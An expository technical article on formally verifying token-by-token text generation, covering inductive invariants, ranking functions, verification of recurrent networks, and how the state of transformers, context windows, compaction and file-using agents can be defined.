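# Formal verification of token-by-token text generation by language models

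## Loops, invariants and how a language model writes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement on every possible run, whereas testing checks only some runs. Language models are awkward to verify because they write in a loop. The model takes the text so far, picks one *token* (an item of its fixed vocabulary, such as a word piece or a punctuation mark), appends it and runs again on the longer text. Nothing in the model determines in advance how many times the loop will repeat. Verifying generated text therefore largely means proving things about a loop, and computer scientists have had a method for that since the middle of the last century.

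### Proving a statement about every step

The method starts from a *transition system*, which consists of a set of states, a set of starting states, and a rule for which states can follow which. For a small program, a state is the current values of the variables. A *trace* is a sequence of states that begins at a starting state and obeys the rule at each step, and a state is *reachable* if it appears in some trace. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (Bradley, 2010) gives these definitions for finite-state systems, but they also apply to programs whose variables can be any whole number. An *invariant* is a statement true of every reachable state.

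Here is about the smallest loop that shows the method at work:

```
x = 0
repeat forever:
    x = x + 2
```

The claim is that x is never 7. The loop runs forever, so listing the values of x cannot prove it. A proof by induction would check that the claim holds at the start and that no step can break it. The claim holds at the start, where x is 0. But if x is 5, the claim holds and the next step makes x 7. The loop never reaches 5, but "x is not 7" does not rule out 5, so the induction fails even though the claim is true.

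The repair is to prove something stronger. Take "x is even". Zero is even, an even number plus 2 is even, and no even number is 7. A statement that passes the check at the start and the check on the step is an *inductive invariant*. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) names the conditions on such a statement I as follows:

- Initiation: I is true of every starting state.
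- Consecution: if I is true of a state s, and s′ can follow s, then I is true of s′.
- Safety: I is false of every bad state (here, of x = 7).

Initiation and consecution together make I true of every reachable state, however long the run, and we can prove this without running the loop. The invariant can also be true of unreachable states. For example, "x is even" is true of −4, which this loop never produces. The proof still works as long as the invariant excludes every bad state, and allowing these extra states is usually what makes the proof short.

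True statements commonly fail consecution. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives the example of a loop with two variables, x and y, that both start at 1. Each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x (using the old x), so the values run (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7), and y is always at least 1. But "y ≥ 1" is not inductive, because it doesn't restrict x, and a step from x = −1, y = 1 gives y = 0. Adding "x ≥ 0", which is inductive by itself, fixes this, and "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" is inductive.

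Bradley then changes only the update to x, so that each step replaces x by x + y. The statement "y ≥ 1" is still not inductive without "x ≥ 0", and now "x ≥ 0" is not inductive without "y ≥ 1" either. The two are inductive together, so a proof has to establish them at the same time rather than one after the other. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) makes the general point that each smaller statement in an invariant must be true of all reachable states, but only their conjunction has to be inductive.

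So the work is in finding the right statement rather than checking it. *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019) gives the standard result that a system is safe exactly when it has a safe inductive invariant. The argument above shows that a system with such an invariant is safe. For the converse, the invariant can be "this state is reachable", which is true at the start and preserved by every step. That invariant is useful in practice only if someone can express it in a form that a person or a solver can check.

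For a system with n true-or-false variables, the search always ends because there are only 2ⁿ states. Bradley's 2010 algorithm finds either a strengthening that works or a trace leading to a bad state after at most 2ⁿ + 1 rounds of its outer loop. This guarantee does not extend to unbounded data. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, note that finding a suitable invariant automatically is then typically undecidable, meaning that no algorithm succeeds on every case. A common response is to search only among statements of a chosen form, such as bounds on each variable, and accept that the search may find nothing.

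### Why a thousand good steps are not a proof

Suppose a counter c starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step. The claim "c is at most 1,000" is true at the start and after each of the first 1,000 steps, but it fails at step 1,001. A test that covers only the first 1,000 steps can't distinguish this claim from "c is never negative", which always holds. *Interpolating Strong Induction* calls a statement *k-invariant* if it is true in the first k steps, which is what such a test establishes.

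In k-induction, the consecution step assumes that the statement has held for k steps in a row, not just at the current step, and proves that it holds next. The technique is sound and sometimes proves a statement that ordinary induction cannot. It cannot prove "x is not 7", however large k is. Starting from −1,993 and adding 2 each time, x takes a thousand values other than 7 and then reaches 7, and a lower odd starting value gives a counterexample for any larger k.

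Watching a loop run is enough in only one case to know how it will continue. If each state has only one possible successor and the loop returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same steps from then on. A loop that adds to its data at every step never returns to an earlier state.

### Proving that a loop stops

An invariant says nothing about whether a loop ends. For that the tool is a *ranking function*: a non-negative whole number, computed from the state, that falls at every step. Since such a number cannot fall forever, the loop must stop. In the next example x and y start as non-negative whole numbers, and something outside the program, say a coin toss, picks the branch each time round:

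```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    either:  x = x - 1  and  y = y + 1
    or:      y = y - 1
```

The ranking function is 2x + y. It falls by exactly 1 in both branches, and it cannot go below zero because the loop only runs while both variables are positive. From x = 3 and y = 2, the loop therefore ends within 8 rounds, however the coin lands. Neither variable works alone, because x stays the same in the lower branch and y rises in the upper one.

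Wiedijk, in *A large routine*, credits Alan Turing with having the main ideas behind both tools by June 1949, in a three-page paper that proves a program for the factorial n! correct. Turing presented it at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the catalogue entry for the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, has rewritten the proof for a modern checking tool. The outer loop has a counter r and a running result u. Its invariant is "0 ≤ r ≤ n and u = r!", and its ranking function is n − r. The ranking function shows that the loop ends. It can only end once r has reached n, and the invariant then gives u = n!.

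### Safety and liveness

The division in Turing's proof applies more generally. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the model writing a particular customer's phone number. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the model finishing its reply.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety and liveness precisely by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences. It is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, if a reply must not contain a phone number, no later token can undo writing one. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A reply that has rambled for ten thousand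 tokens might still finish on the next one, so no finite part of it can show that it will never finish. A program that monitors the text during generation can therefore detect a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "the reply finishes, and every bracket in it is closed" splits into a safety property, "the reply never finishes with a bracket open", and a liveness property, "the reply finishes". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. The two parts need different proofs, an invariant for safety and an argument in the style of a ranking function for liveness. This pairing had rested on practical experience until Alpern and Schneider (1986) set out to demonstrate it formally in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*.

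A safety proof can be less impressive than it seems. The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a model that returned an empty reply to every question would never leak a phone number.

### The generation loop

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that relates every position in a sequence to the positions before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe generation with a function F that maps a sequence of tokens to one further token. Each step turns a sequence w into w followed by F(w), and the next step applies F to the result. In their account the number of steps is set beforehand. The loop that people run in practice has a different exit. The vocabulary includes an *end token*, whose choice stops generation, and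 the operator adds a length limit in case it never comes:

```
prefix  = prompt
written = 0
repeat:
    p       = model(prefix)      # a probability for each token
    token   = choose(p)          # the decoding rule
    prefix  = prefix + token
    written = written + 1
until token is the end token or written = limit
```

The *prefix* is the sequence of tokens so far, including the prompt. In a real system, the *context window*, the largest number of tokens the model can read at one step, limits the prefix's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. Runs have still become long because many models now write a *chain of thought*, intermediate tokens that they reread before giving an answer.

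The line with `choose` is where the variety comes in. The network's own computation is deterministic: the same prefix gives the same probabilities. What happens next depends on the decoding rule. *Greedy* decoding takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Top-k* sampling first discards all but the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale what is left and draw from it. Suppose the prefix is "The cat sat on the" and only four tokens are in play:

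| Decoding rule | mat | sofa | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

Which of these probabilities are zero matters more for a proof than their sizes. The *support* is the set of tokens that the decoder has a nonzero probability of choosing, and it determines which states can follow each state. Greedy decoding allows one successor for each prefix. Top-k with k = 2 allows two, so there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 1,000 tokens, and an invariant must hold for all of them.

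A language model's last operation is usually the softmax function, which turns a score aᵢ for each token into the probability exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). Since exp is never zero, plain sampling in exact arithmetic can produce any token at every step, and therefore any text up to the length limit. The claim "The model never writes this phone number" is then false for any such model, however small the probability. Rounding in a real computer may turn some tiny probabilities into zero, but that is a poor basis for a guarantee.

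Some facts about this loop are easy to prove. The limit minus the number of tokens written is a ranking function, so the loop always stops, though possibly in the middle of a sentence. "The prefix begins with the prompt" is an inductive invariant because the loop only appends tokens. Neither proof depends on how the model works, so both would hold even if `choose` picked tokens at random.

The phone number example is different. If we take the prefix as the state, which is one possible choice, consecution requires that whenever the invariant is true of a prefix, it stays true after the decoder appends any token in the support for that prefix. This is a claim about what a very large network computes on every prefix the invariant allows, including prefixes the network would never write. It remains open which statements about the text, beyond those that hold for any model, can be proved for every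 step of a run of any length.

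## Invariants for recurrent networks, whose state has a fixed size

Recurrent neural networks, which people used for speech and text before transformers replaced them, also run in a loop. At each step, a recurrent network reads one input along with its *memory units*, which are numbers it stored at the end of the previous step. The number of memory units never changes, so the memory is the same size after ten thousand inputs as after ten. Researchers have found inductive invariants for such networks and checked them automatically.

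Jacoby and colleagues explain their method on a network with one memory unit, m:

```
m = 0
for each input x:
    v = max(0, m + x)
    output v
    m = v
```

The ReLU function, max(0, ·), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the network outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

### Unrolling

If a property concerns only the first T steps, one way to verify it is to unroll the recurrent network into T copies, each of which passes its hidden state to the next. The result is a *feed-forward* network, in which data flows once from input to output, so we can apply existing tools for verifying such networks. The unrolled network computes exactly what the original computes in T steps, so unrolling loses no precision.

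Unrolling a recurrent network for T steps multiplies its number of neurons by T, so a network of 220 neurons becomes one of 4,400 after 20 steps and nearly 40,000 after 180. Jacoby and colleagues note that verifying even simple feed-forward networks is NP-complete, with a worst-case running time exponential in the number of neurons. Unrolling has therefore worked mainly for small networks and short inputs, whereas real speech systems can run for hundreds of steps.

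### One step in place of many

The alternative is to examine a single step at an unspecified time and use an invariant in place of all the earlier steps. Jacoby and colleagues do this with a "snapshot network", which removes the recurrence by turning each memory unit into an ordinary input and adds another input, t, for the time. The snapshot network is one neuron larger than the original, however large T is.

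Replacing the memory with a free input loses too much information, because the input could take any value, including values the memory never holds. So they add a constraint that bounds each memory input as a function of t. The verification then takes two queries to a verification tool for feed-forward networks. Such a tool takes a network, a constraint on its inputs and a constraint on its outputs, and searches for an input that satisfies both constraints. To prove a property, we ask the tool to find a violation, and the proof succeeds if it reports that none exists.

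In the toy example, every input lies between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the output stays below 16 during the first 5 steps. The proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1).

- At the start, t = 1 and m = 0, and 0 ≤ 3 × 0 holds.
- The first query concerns the step. Suppose m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3. Then v = max(0, m + x) is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. Since v becomes the memory at time t + 1, the invariant requires v ≤ 3t, which is what we have. The tool finds no violation, so the bound is inductive.
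- The second query concerns the property. With t at most 5, m is at most 12, and with x at most 3 the output is at most 15. The tool finds no way to reach 16, and the claim holds.

The limit of 5 steps is part of the claim. Six inputs of 3 in a row produce an output of 18.

To find the number 3 in the invariant automatically, Jacoby and colleagues fix the form of the bound as m ≤ α(t − 1) and run a binary search for α. If the search tries α = 2, the first query has a counterexample, since an input of 3 at the first step puts 3 into the memory where the bound allows only 2. The search then raises α. If it tries α = 4, the bound is inductive but allows a memory of 16 at step 5, so the second query returns a violation. The violation is spurious, because the real memory is at most 12 at that point, so the search lowers α. It continues until both queries succeed or the range becomes too small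 to divide further. For this network, α must be at least 3 for the first query to succeed and below 3.25 for the second.

If the search fails, either the property is false or it is true but no straight-line bound is good enough to prove it, and the method cannot determine which. Any proof the method finds is reliable, because the bounded snapshot allows every memory value that the real network can produce, as well as some that it cannot.

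Several memory units in one layer make the search harder, since each unit can feed all the others. One of the paper's examples has two units, and the first one's next value is max(0, m₁ + m₂ − x). If m₂ is always 0, the bound m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) is inductive, because 8(t − 1) + 3 is at most 8t. But m₂ can be positive, and if its bound is loosened to 2(t − 1), the argument for m₁ fails from the fourth step on, where the sum can reach 24 + 6 + 3 = 33 but the bound allows only 32. Bradley's second example had the same problem, since neither statement was inductive without the other. Jacoby and colleagues solve for all the unknown slopes in a layer at once. Their solver either returns slopes that work together or reports that none exist. It must consider every time step up to T, so the method still depends somewhat on sequence length, but it handles one layer at a time and was never the slow part in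 their experiments.

### Recognising speakers

The experiments used networks that identify which of 20 people is talking. The six main networks had about 220 neurons each, mostly in layers without memory, with two, four or eight memory units in one or two layers. Each test repeated one of 25 fixed input vectors for T steps, with T between 2 and 20, and allowed every number in the vector to shift by up to 0.01 at each step. The verification checked only whether such shifts could lift the second-placed speaker above the first at step T, so a proof did not rule out a third speaker overtaking both.

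To compare their method with unrolling, Jacoby and colleagues trained an extra, smaller network that the unrolling tool could accept. At 180 steps, their method finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

On the six main networks the method proved 1,919 of 2,850 cases, or 67%, with a median time of about 5 seconds and a maximum of about 95 minutes. The other 931 were inconclusive. The average hides how quickly the method runs out, as the number of proofs out of 25 at four sequence lengths shows:

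| Memory units | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With eight units in a single layer, almost nothing could be proved beyond two steps. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the bounds. A line such as α(t − 1) keeps rising, but the values in a trained network usually level off, so the bound gets looser with every step. It also can't express a constant limit such as "m never exceeds 5". Values can also grow faster than any line. If the toy network's output fed a second unit that also added up its inputs, that unit could hold 3, then 3 + 6, then 3 + 6 + 9, which grows with the square of t. A line that stays above these values for the first T steps has to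 be steeper for larger T.

The 2020 result covers linear bounds on a handful of memory units, and every query includes a time limit. The networks are the simplest recurrent kind. The paper leaves LSTMs and GRUs, whose internal gates control what the memory keeps, for future work.

### Proofs with no time limit

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, removed the time limit. They study a recurrent network that controls something, such as a cart with a pole balanced on it, so a state consists of the network's memory and the position of the cart and pole. They prove that verifying requirements with no time limit is undecidable in general. Their procedure can therefore stop without an answer, but any proof it returns covers runs of any length.

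They compute sets of states instead of fixing a formula and adjusting its numbers, and they do this in two ways. The first starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable in one step, then two, and so on. If a round adds nothing new, the set contains every reachable state and is the smallest possible invariant. The second starts from all states, reachable or not, and applies the step repeatedly, which shrinks the set. If all the states that remain after some number of rounds meet the requirement, then every run meets it from that step on, and a direct check covers the earlier steps.

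The cart had to stay near the centre forever, and the pole's angle had to stay under a given limit forever. Hosseini and colleagues proved this for a network with two layers of 16 memory units, taking less than 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. A network with a single layer of 16 units violated the requirement for all four limits. For a single layer of 32 units, two of the four searches ran past the cut-off of 10,000 seconds. The method replaces the sines and cosines in the cart's physics with straight-line pieces, so the proofs concern that approximation.

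They also improved on unrolling for questions with a time limit. For a simulated lunar lander controlled by two layers of 32 units, unrolling took more than two hours for 5 steps and exceeded the cut-off at 6. Their method, which combines quick bounds with an exact solver, took about a minute for 5 steps and under ten minutes for 10.

### Bounds carried step by step

Most other work on recurrent networks covers only sequences of a fixed length, not every length. It computes bounds on the hidden values at step 1, uses them to compute bounds at step 2, and continues to the end of the sequence. The usual goal is to prove *robustness*, meaning that small changes to the input do not change the network's answer. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to speech classification. It uses regions with flat faces as bounds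 and tightens them where a proof fails. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies a related representation, the star set, to LSTMs.

Errors build up in these methods. ReLU follows one straight line below zero and another above it, so the tool's bound is exact if it can show that a neuron's input stays on one side. If the possible range crosses zero, the tool encloses the bend between two straight lines, and the enclosure includes values that the neuron never produces. In a recurrent network, these extra values carry into the next step, which adds more. After enough steps the bounds are too wide to prove anything, even about a robust network.

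Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the surplus by splitting a neuron whose range crosses zero into a negative and a positive case, each of which is exact for that neuron. In their example, the bounds put the correct class's score at 0.18 or more and a rival's at 0.21 or less, which doesn't prove that the correct class wins. After one split, the bounds prove it in both cases. Each further split can double the number of cases, so they rank the neurons by their influence on the answer and split only a few.

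Lin and Hong tested networks with up to 128 memory units on sequences of up to 45 steps, far larger than anything in the invariant experiments. For each of 50 samples, they widened the allowed change to the input until the plain bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could recover the proof at that width. On sequences of pen strokes, splitting recovered 30 of 50 for a 16-unit network reading 30 steps. For 128 units and 45 steps, it recovered 6 of 50 with ReLU and 1 of 50 with tanh, a smooth activation function. They also tried LSTMs of up to 32 units. At 7 steps, the longest sequences they used for LSTMs, splitting recovered between 8 and 15 of 50 samples, depending on the network's size.

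In all of these robustness tests the inputs come from outside, whereas a language model's next input includes its own last output. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies recurrent networks with that kind of feedback. Zhang and Xu compute the exact set of states that the system can reach after a fixed number of steps. Describing that set takes an extra yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose input range crosses zero, and these variables accumulate over the steps. To limit this growth, the user can cap their number and accept a set that is somewhat too large. Zhang and Xu demonstrate the trade-off on a network with 10 hidden neurons after 5 steps.

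### Extracted automata and sampling

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) instead replaced the network with a finite-state machine. They divided the possible memory values into a finite number of groups, and the machine moves between the groups as the network does. Standard tools can check such a machine for runs of any length. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of memory units, which restricts the approach to small networks. They also consider invariants hard to compute precisely for nonlinear networks and often too conservative to determine whether a property holds.

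Marzari and Marchesini propose estimating by sampling instead of proving. They train GRUs to steer through a grid, then estimate the share of memory states possible at a given position that would make the network drive into an obstacle. A method based on bounds took 223 seconds for a network of 4 units and 1,051 seconds for one of 8, and it did not finish within 45 minutes for one of 12. Sampling took milliseconds for networks of up to 32 units. For the 8-unit network, sampling put the share at 13.4%, against 13.0% from the bounds. Marzari and Marchesini claim an error of at most about one percentage point with 99% confidence, but this depends on a second trained network that predicts which memory states can occur.

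An estimate like this is useful for comparing two controllers, but much less useful when even one violation is unacceptable. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so a margin 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many samples. A violation rate below the margin can't be distinguished from zero.

### What made the proofs possible

The successful invariant proofs were all for networks whose state has a fixed size. The snapshot network has one input for each memory unit, so a single query about it covers a step at any time. If the memory gained new numbers at every step, there would be a different network to check at each length. Comparing the set of states after one round with the set after the next also requires all the states to be lists of the same length. Recurrent networks have a fixed-size state by design, as do some recent language models.

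At each step, the inputs also came from a known set that was narrow enough for the bounds to remain useful. In the toy example, they lay between −3 and 3, and a single input of 1,000 would break the invariant at once. The speaker networks received a fixed vector with changes of at most 0.01, and the cart's controller received positions that followed from known equations.

Finally, the properties were all linear inequalities, such as "the output stays below 16", "this speaker's score exceeds that one's" and "the angle stays under the limit". Feed-forward verification tools accept these directly, but nobody has such an inequality for "the reply contains no false statement about a living person". The speaker proofs also concerned the ranking of two scores at one step, whereas a requirement on generated text usually concerns the whole sequence of choices.

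## What counts as the state when a transformer generates text

The proofs for recurrent networks relied on a memory of fixed size. A transformer has no memory units, but modeling its text generation as a transition system still requires a state. That state could be the prefix, the numbers that the software stores while running the model, or the most recent tokens that fit in the context window.

A state must determine which tokens the decoder can choose next and, together with the chosen token, what the next state is. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) informally calls a language model finite-state if it has only finitely many next-symbol distributions, but two prefixes with the same distribution can be different states. Suppose a model has the same distribution after "(" as after "((". Adding one closing bracket to each gives "()", which is balanced, and "(()", which is not, so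 a good model will continue them differently.

### The prefix

The prefix can serve as the state because, with the model's weights and the decoding rule fixed, it alone determines the probabilities of the next token. Each step adds one token, so no run returns to an earlier prefix. Every prefix longer than the prompt has exactly one predecessor, which we get by deleting its last token. The prefixes that can follow a given prompt therefore form a tree. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use this tree as their state graph because the absence of cycles lets them compute probabilities in a single backward pass.

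In theory the tree has no maximum depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that the length of the input is not a parameter of a transformer. The same weights can process a text of any length, as a finite automaton can.

### The stored keys and values

Running the whole prefix through the model again for every new token would repeat most of the work, so software stores intermediate results. Each layer has several *attention heads*, and each head computes three lists of numbers for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, a head compares the position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. No position depends on later ones, so appending a token leaves every existing key and value unchanged. The software keeps them in the *key-value cache* and computes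 only the new token's entry.

Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* that this cache is an exact state, meaning that the cache and the next token determine the next cache and the probabilities that follow. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a real computer can round differently if it adds the same numbers in another order.

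The cache is large. GPT-2-small, a 2019 model that Pakniyat uses as the running example, has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 numbers in each key and each value. Each token therefore adds 18,432 numbers to the cache, and a full window of 1,024 tokens takes about 19 million. Pakniyat describes the cache as a minimal summary of the past, but it is minimal only in a technical sense, because the model can recompute all of it from the prefix, which takes two bytes per token to store.

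The cache has one entry per token, so it also grows at every step and never returns to an earlier state. Its only possible predecessor is the same cache without the last entry, so the graph is again a tree. This remains true with rounding, which limits the values each stored number can take but not how many numbers are stored. "No fixed state" is therefore right for both the prefix and the cache in the sense that the state has no fixed size.

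### The last W tokens

Real systems limit the window to some number of tokens, W. If the software deletes the oldest token whenever the window is full, and the model reads only what remains, the state is the last W tokens, so there are finitely many states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 8,192, the number of full windows is 50,000 to the power 8,192, which has about 38,500 digits.

Some of the theory for finite systems now applies. If we write each token with 16 bits, a full window is a list of 131,072 true-or-false variables, and Bradley's algorithm must end within 2¹³¹⁰⁷² + 1 rounds, a bound too large to be useful in practice. The size of the state space doesn't by itself rule out verification, because Bradley's algorithm does not list the states, and one short invariant can cover an enormous number of them. But the rule that takes one state to the next is the entire network,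 and a finite window doesn't make that rule simpler.

Training doesn't come close to covering the states either. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) estimate that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions and was trained on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

Current windows are much larger than 8,192. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million for Claude Opus 5.5 and 500,000 for Opus 4.8. What the state is depends on what a system does when it fills the window:

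| System | State | Bounded? | Can a state recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Prefix of at most W tokens | Yes | No |
| Slides the window | Last W tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises and continues | Current contents of the window | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps files outside | Window and files | Only by storage | Yes |

### Stopping when the window is full

The context window must hold both the prompt and the reply, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, so a prompt of n tokens leaves room for at most W − n steps. Every run therefore ends, the tree has finite depth, and "for a run of any length" means "for a run of up to W − n steps".

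This makes exhaustive checking possible in principle but rarely practical. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, so even top-k sampling with k = 2 would leave up to 2¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰ replies of that length to check.

### Sliding the window

Chat interfaces can drop the oldest text first, according to Anthropic. Different histories can then lead to the same window, so the state graph is no longer a tree. For example, with a three-token window and a vocabulary of 0 and 1, the window 101 is followed by 010 or 011, and 010 can also follow 001.

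Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer on 40 binary digits in which the previous three determined each new one. Suppose a model follows this rule exactly: the next digit is 1 if the last three contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Greedy decoding then moves between the eight full windows as follows:

```
001 → 011 → 110 → 100 → 001
101 → 010 → 101
000 → 000
111 → 111
```

If the prompt is 001, the statement "the window is 001, 011, 110 or 100" is an inductive invariant, because it is true at the start and each of the four windows leads to another of the four. The model therefore never writes 111, however long it runs. So a sliding window allows a proof by invariant for generated text, at least when there are only eight possible windows.

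The proof fails under plain sampling, because sampling can produce any sequence of digits and so can take the model from any window to any other in exactly three steps. *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources* (2026) gives the general version, in which a source with a memory of d bits goes from any window to any other in d steps with probability at least bᵈ if every bit has probability at least b. Every full window is then reachable, so no invariant can exclude one.

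Decoding rules such as top-k, which give some tokens zero probability, are more promising. *Reduction and classification of higher-order Markov chains* (2026) studies how forbidden transitions can split the states into *closed classes*, sets that a run cannot leave once it has entered them. A set passes the consecution check exactly when a run cannot leave it. The paper also examines how many previous symbols are needed to tell whether the next one is forbidden. If the last two tokens were enough, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 2.5 billion pairs, which a computer could check one by one, but nothing in a transformer's design ensures that two are enough.

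Pakniyat, like Zekri and colleagues, treats the sliding window as a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain settles into a single long-run distribution over full windows, whatever the prompt. The speed depends on the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the top tokens. Their toy model needed about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

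The result is of little practical use for a real model. Zekri and colleagues bound the distance from the long-run distribution after n steps by (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/W⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in W steps. From any window, the probabilities of all the destinations sum to 1, so ε can't exceed 1 divided by the number of windows. With the 8,192-token window, the bound stays near 1 until n has about 38,500 digits. Zekri and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶ to compare the toy model with larger ones, but that is already too large for a window of two tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. The result also ignores the end token. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that if the end token leads to a state the process never leaves, no other state is reachable from there.

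Greedy decoding with a sliding window must eventually cycle, because there are finitely many possible windows and one must repeat. Pakniyat presents the repetitive loops of greedy decoding as a direct consequence. But the first repeat could take as many steps as there are possible windows, so this argument can't explain why a model starts looping after a few hundred tokens.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) offers a different explanation. According to its theorem, as the context grows, the last layer's output comes to depend only on the current token, regardless of the number of layers. Generation then approaches a Markov chain whose states are single tokens, and such a chain can quickly fall into a short cycle. The theorem describes a limit, so it does not apply at context lengths where models can still answer questions about a document, which requires more than the latest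 token.

Text can also repeat without the state repeating. A model that has written the same sentence five times may still stop repeating it, because its window also contains the text that came before. A greedy run is certain to continue forever only once its last W tokens match the W tokens from an earlier step. A program that knows the decoding rule could detect this match and prove that the reply will never finish, but it could not prove this from the text alone.

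When software slides the window by dropping the oldest cache entry, the remaining keys and values still depend on that entry's token, because the layers that produced them had already mixed it in. The last W tokens are the whole state only if the software recomputes the cache for the shortened text. Otherwise, the state is the cache, and each layer can carry information from up to one window further back. In a 12-layer model, the next token could then depend on text from about 12 windows ago.

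### Summarising and continuing

Many systems now replace old text with a summary instead of deleting it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that Claude writes on the server to replace the older turns of a conversation. The developer's application can request the summary, or the server can start it automatically when the input reaches a set number of tokens. AWS's *Compaction* explains that, with the automatic version, later requests drop everything before the summary.

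When a system can summarise its context window, the state is the window's current contents plus whether the system is summarising. The state's size is still bounded, but a single step can replace hundreds of thousands of tokens with a few thousand. Many different conversations can lead to the same summary, and the same window contents can occur more than once. If the application decides when to summarise, its code is part of the transition rule.

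The statement "the window contains the user's instruction not to delete files" is an inductive invariant when the system only appends tokens, whatever the network computes. It may become false after the system summarises the window. Anthropic advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt if the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, but a prompt does not guarantee that the summary will keep the instruction. Ordinary code that copies the instruction into every new window would restore the invariant, and the proof would again need no facts about the network.

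A developer can't always inspect the state. OpenAI returns the result of compaction as an encrypted item that contains "key prior state and reasoning" and that people are not meant to interpret, so the developer cannot check whether a given instruction is in it.

The simplest case of repeated summarising is to feed a model its own output again and again with nothing added. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some runs soon start repeating exactly the same text or a short cycle of texts, while others keep producing new text for as long as the experiment lasts. These other runs may still start repeating later, which a finite experiment can't rule out. In a working conversation, new messages arrive between summaries, which makes exact repetition less likely.

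### Keeping files outside the window

An agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out actions for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness, and managing state is one of its jobs. The agent might write notes to a file, lose them from its context window when earlier text is summarized, and later read them back from the file.

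When an agent can read files, its context window alone is no longer a state. Two agents can have identical windows, both ending in a command to read notes.txt, and receive different text because their files differ. The state therefore has to include every file the agent can read. One gigabyte of storage has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so even with fixed storage, the files can easily account for more states than the window. If storage has no limit, the state is unbounded again. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that an agent with such a memory can carry out any computation.

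Some of what an agent reads is not part of its state. In Pakniyat's model, generation pauses when the language model writes a tool call, and the result then enters the window in a single jump. If the result is a web page that someone else can edit, neither the window nor the files determine what it contains. A proof has to treat the page as an outside input. The speaker-recognition proofs did the same with their input vectors, but those vectors were narrowly bounded, while a web page can contain any text that fits in the window.

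## Why so few invariants have been proved for transformer generation

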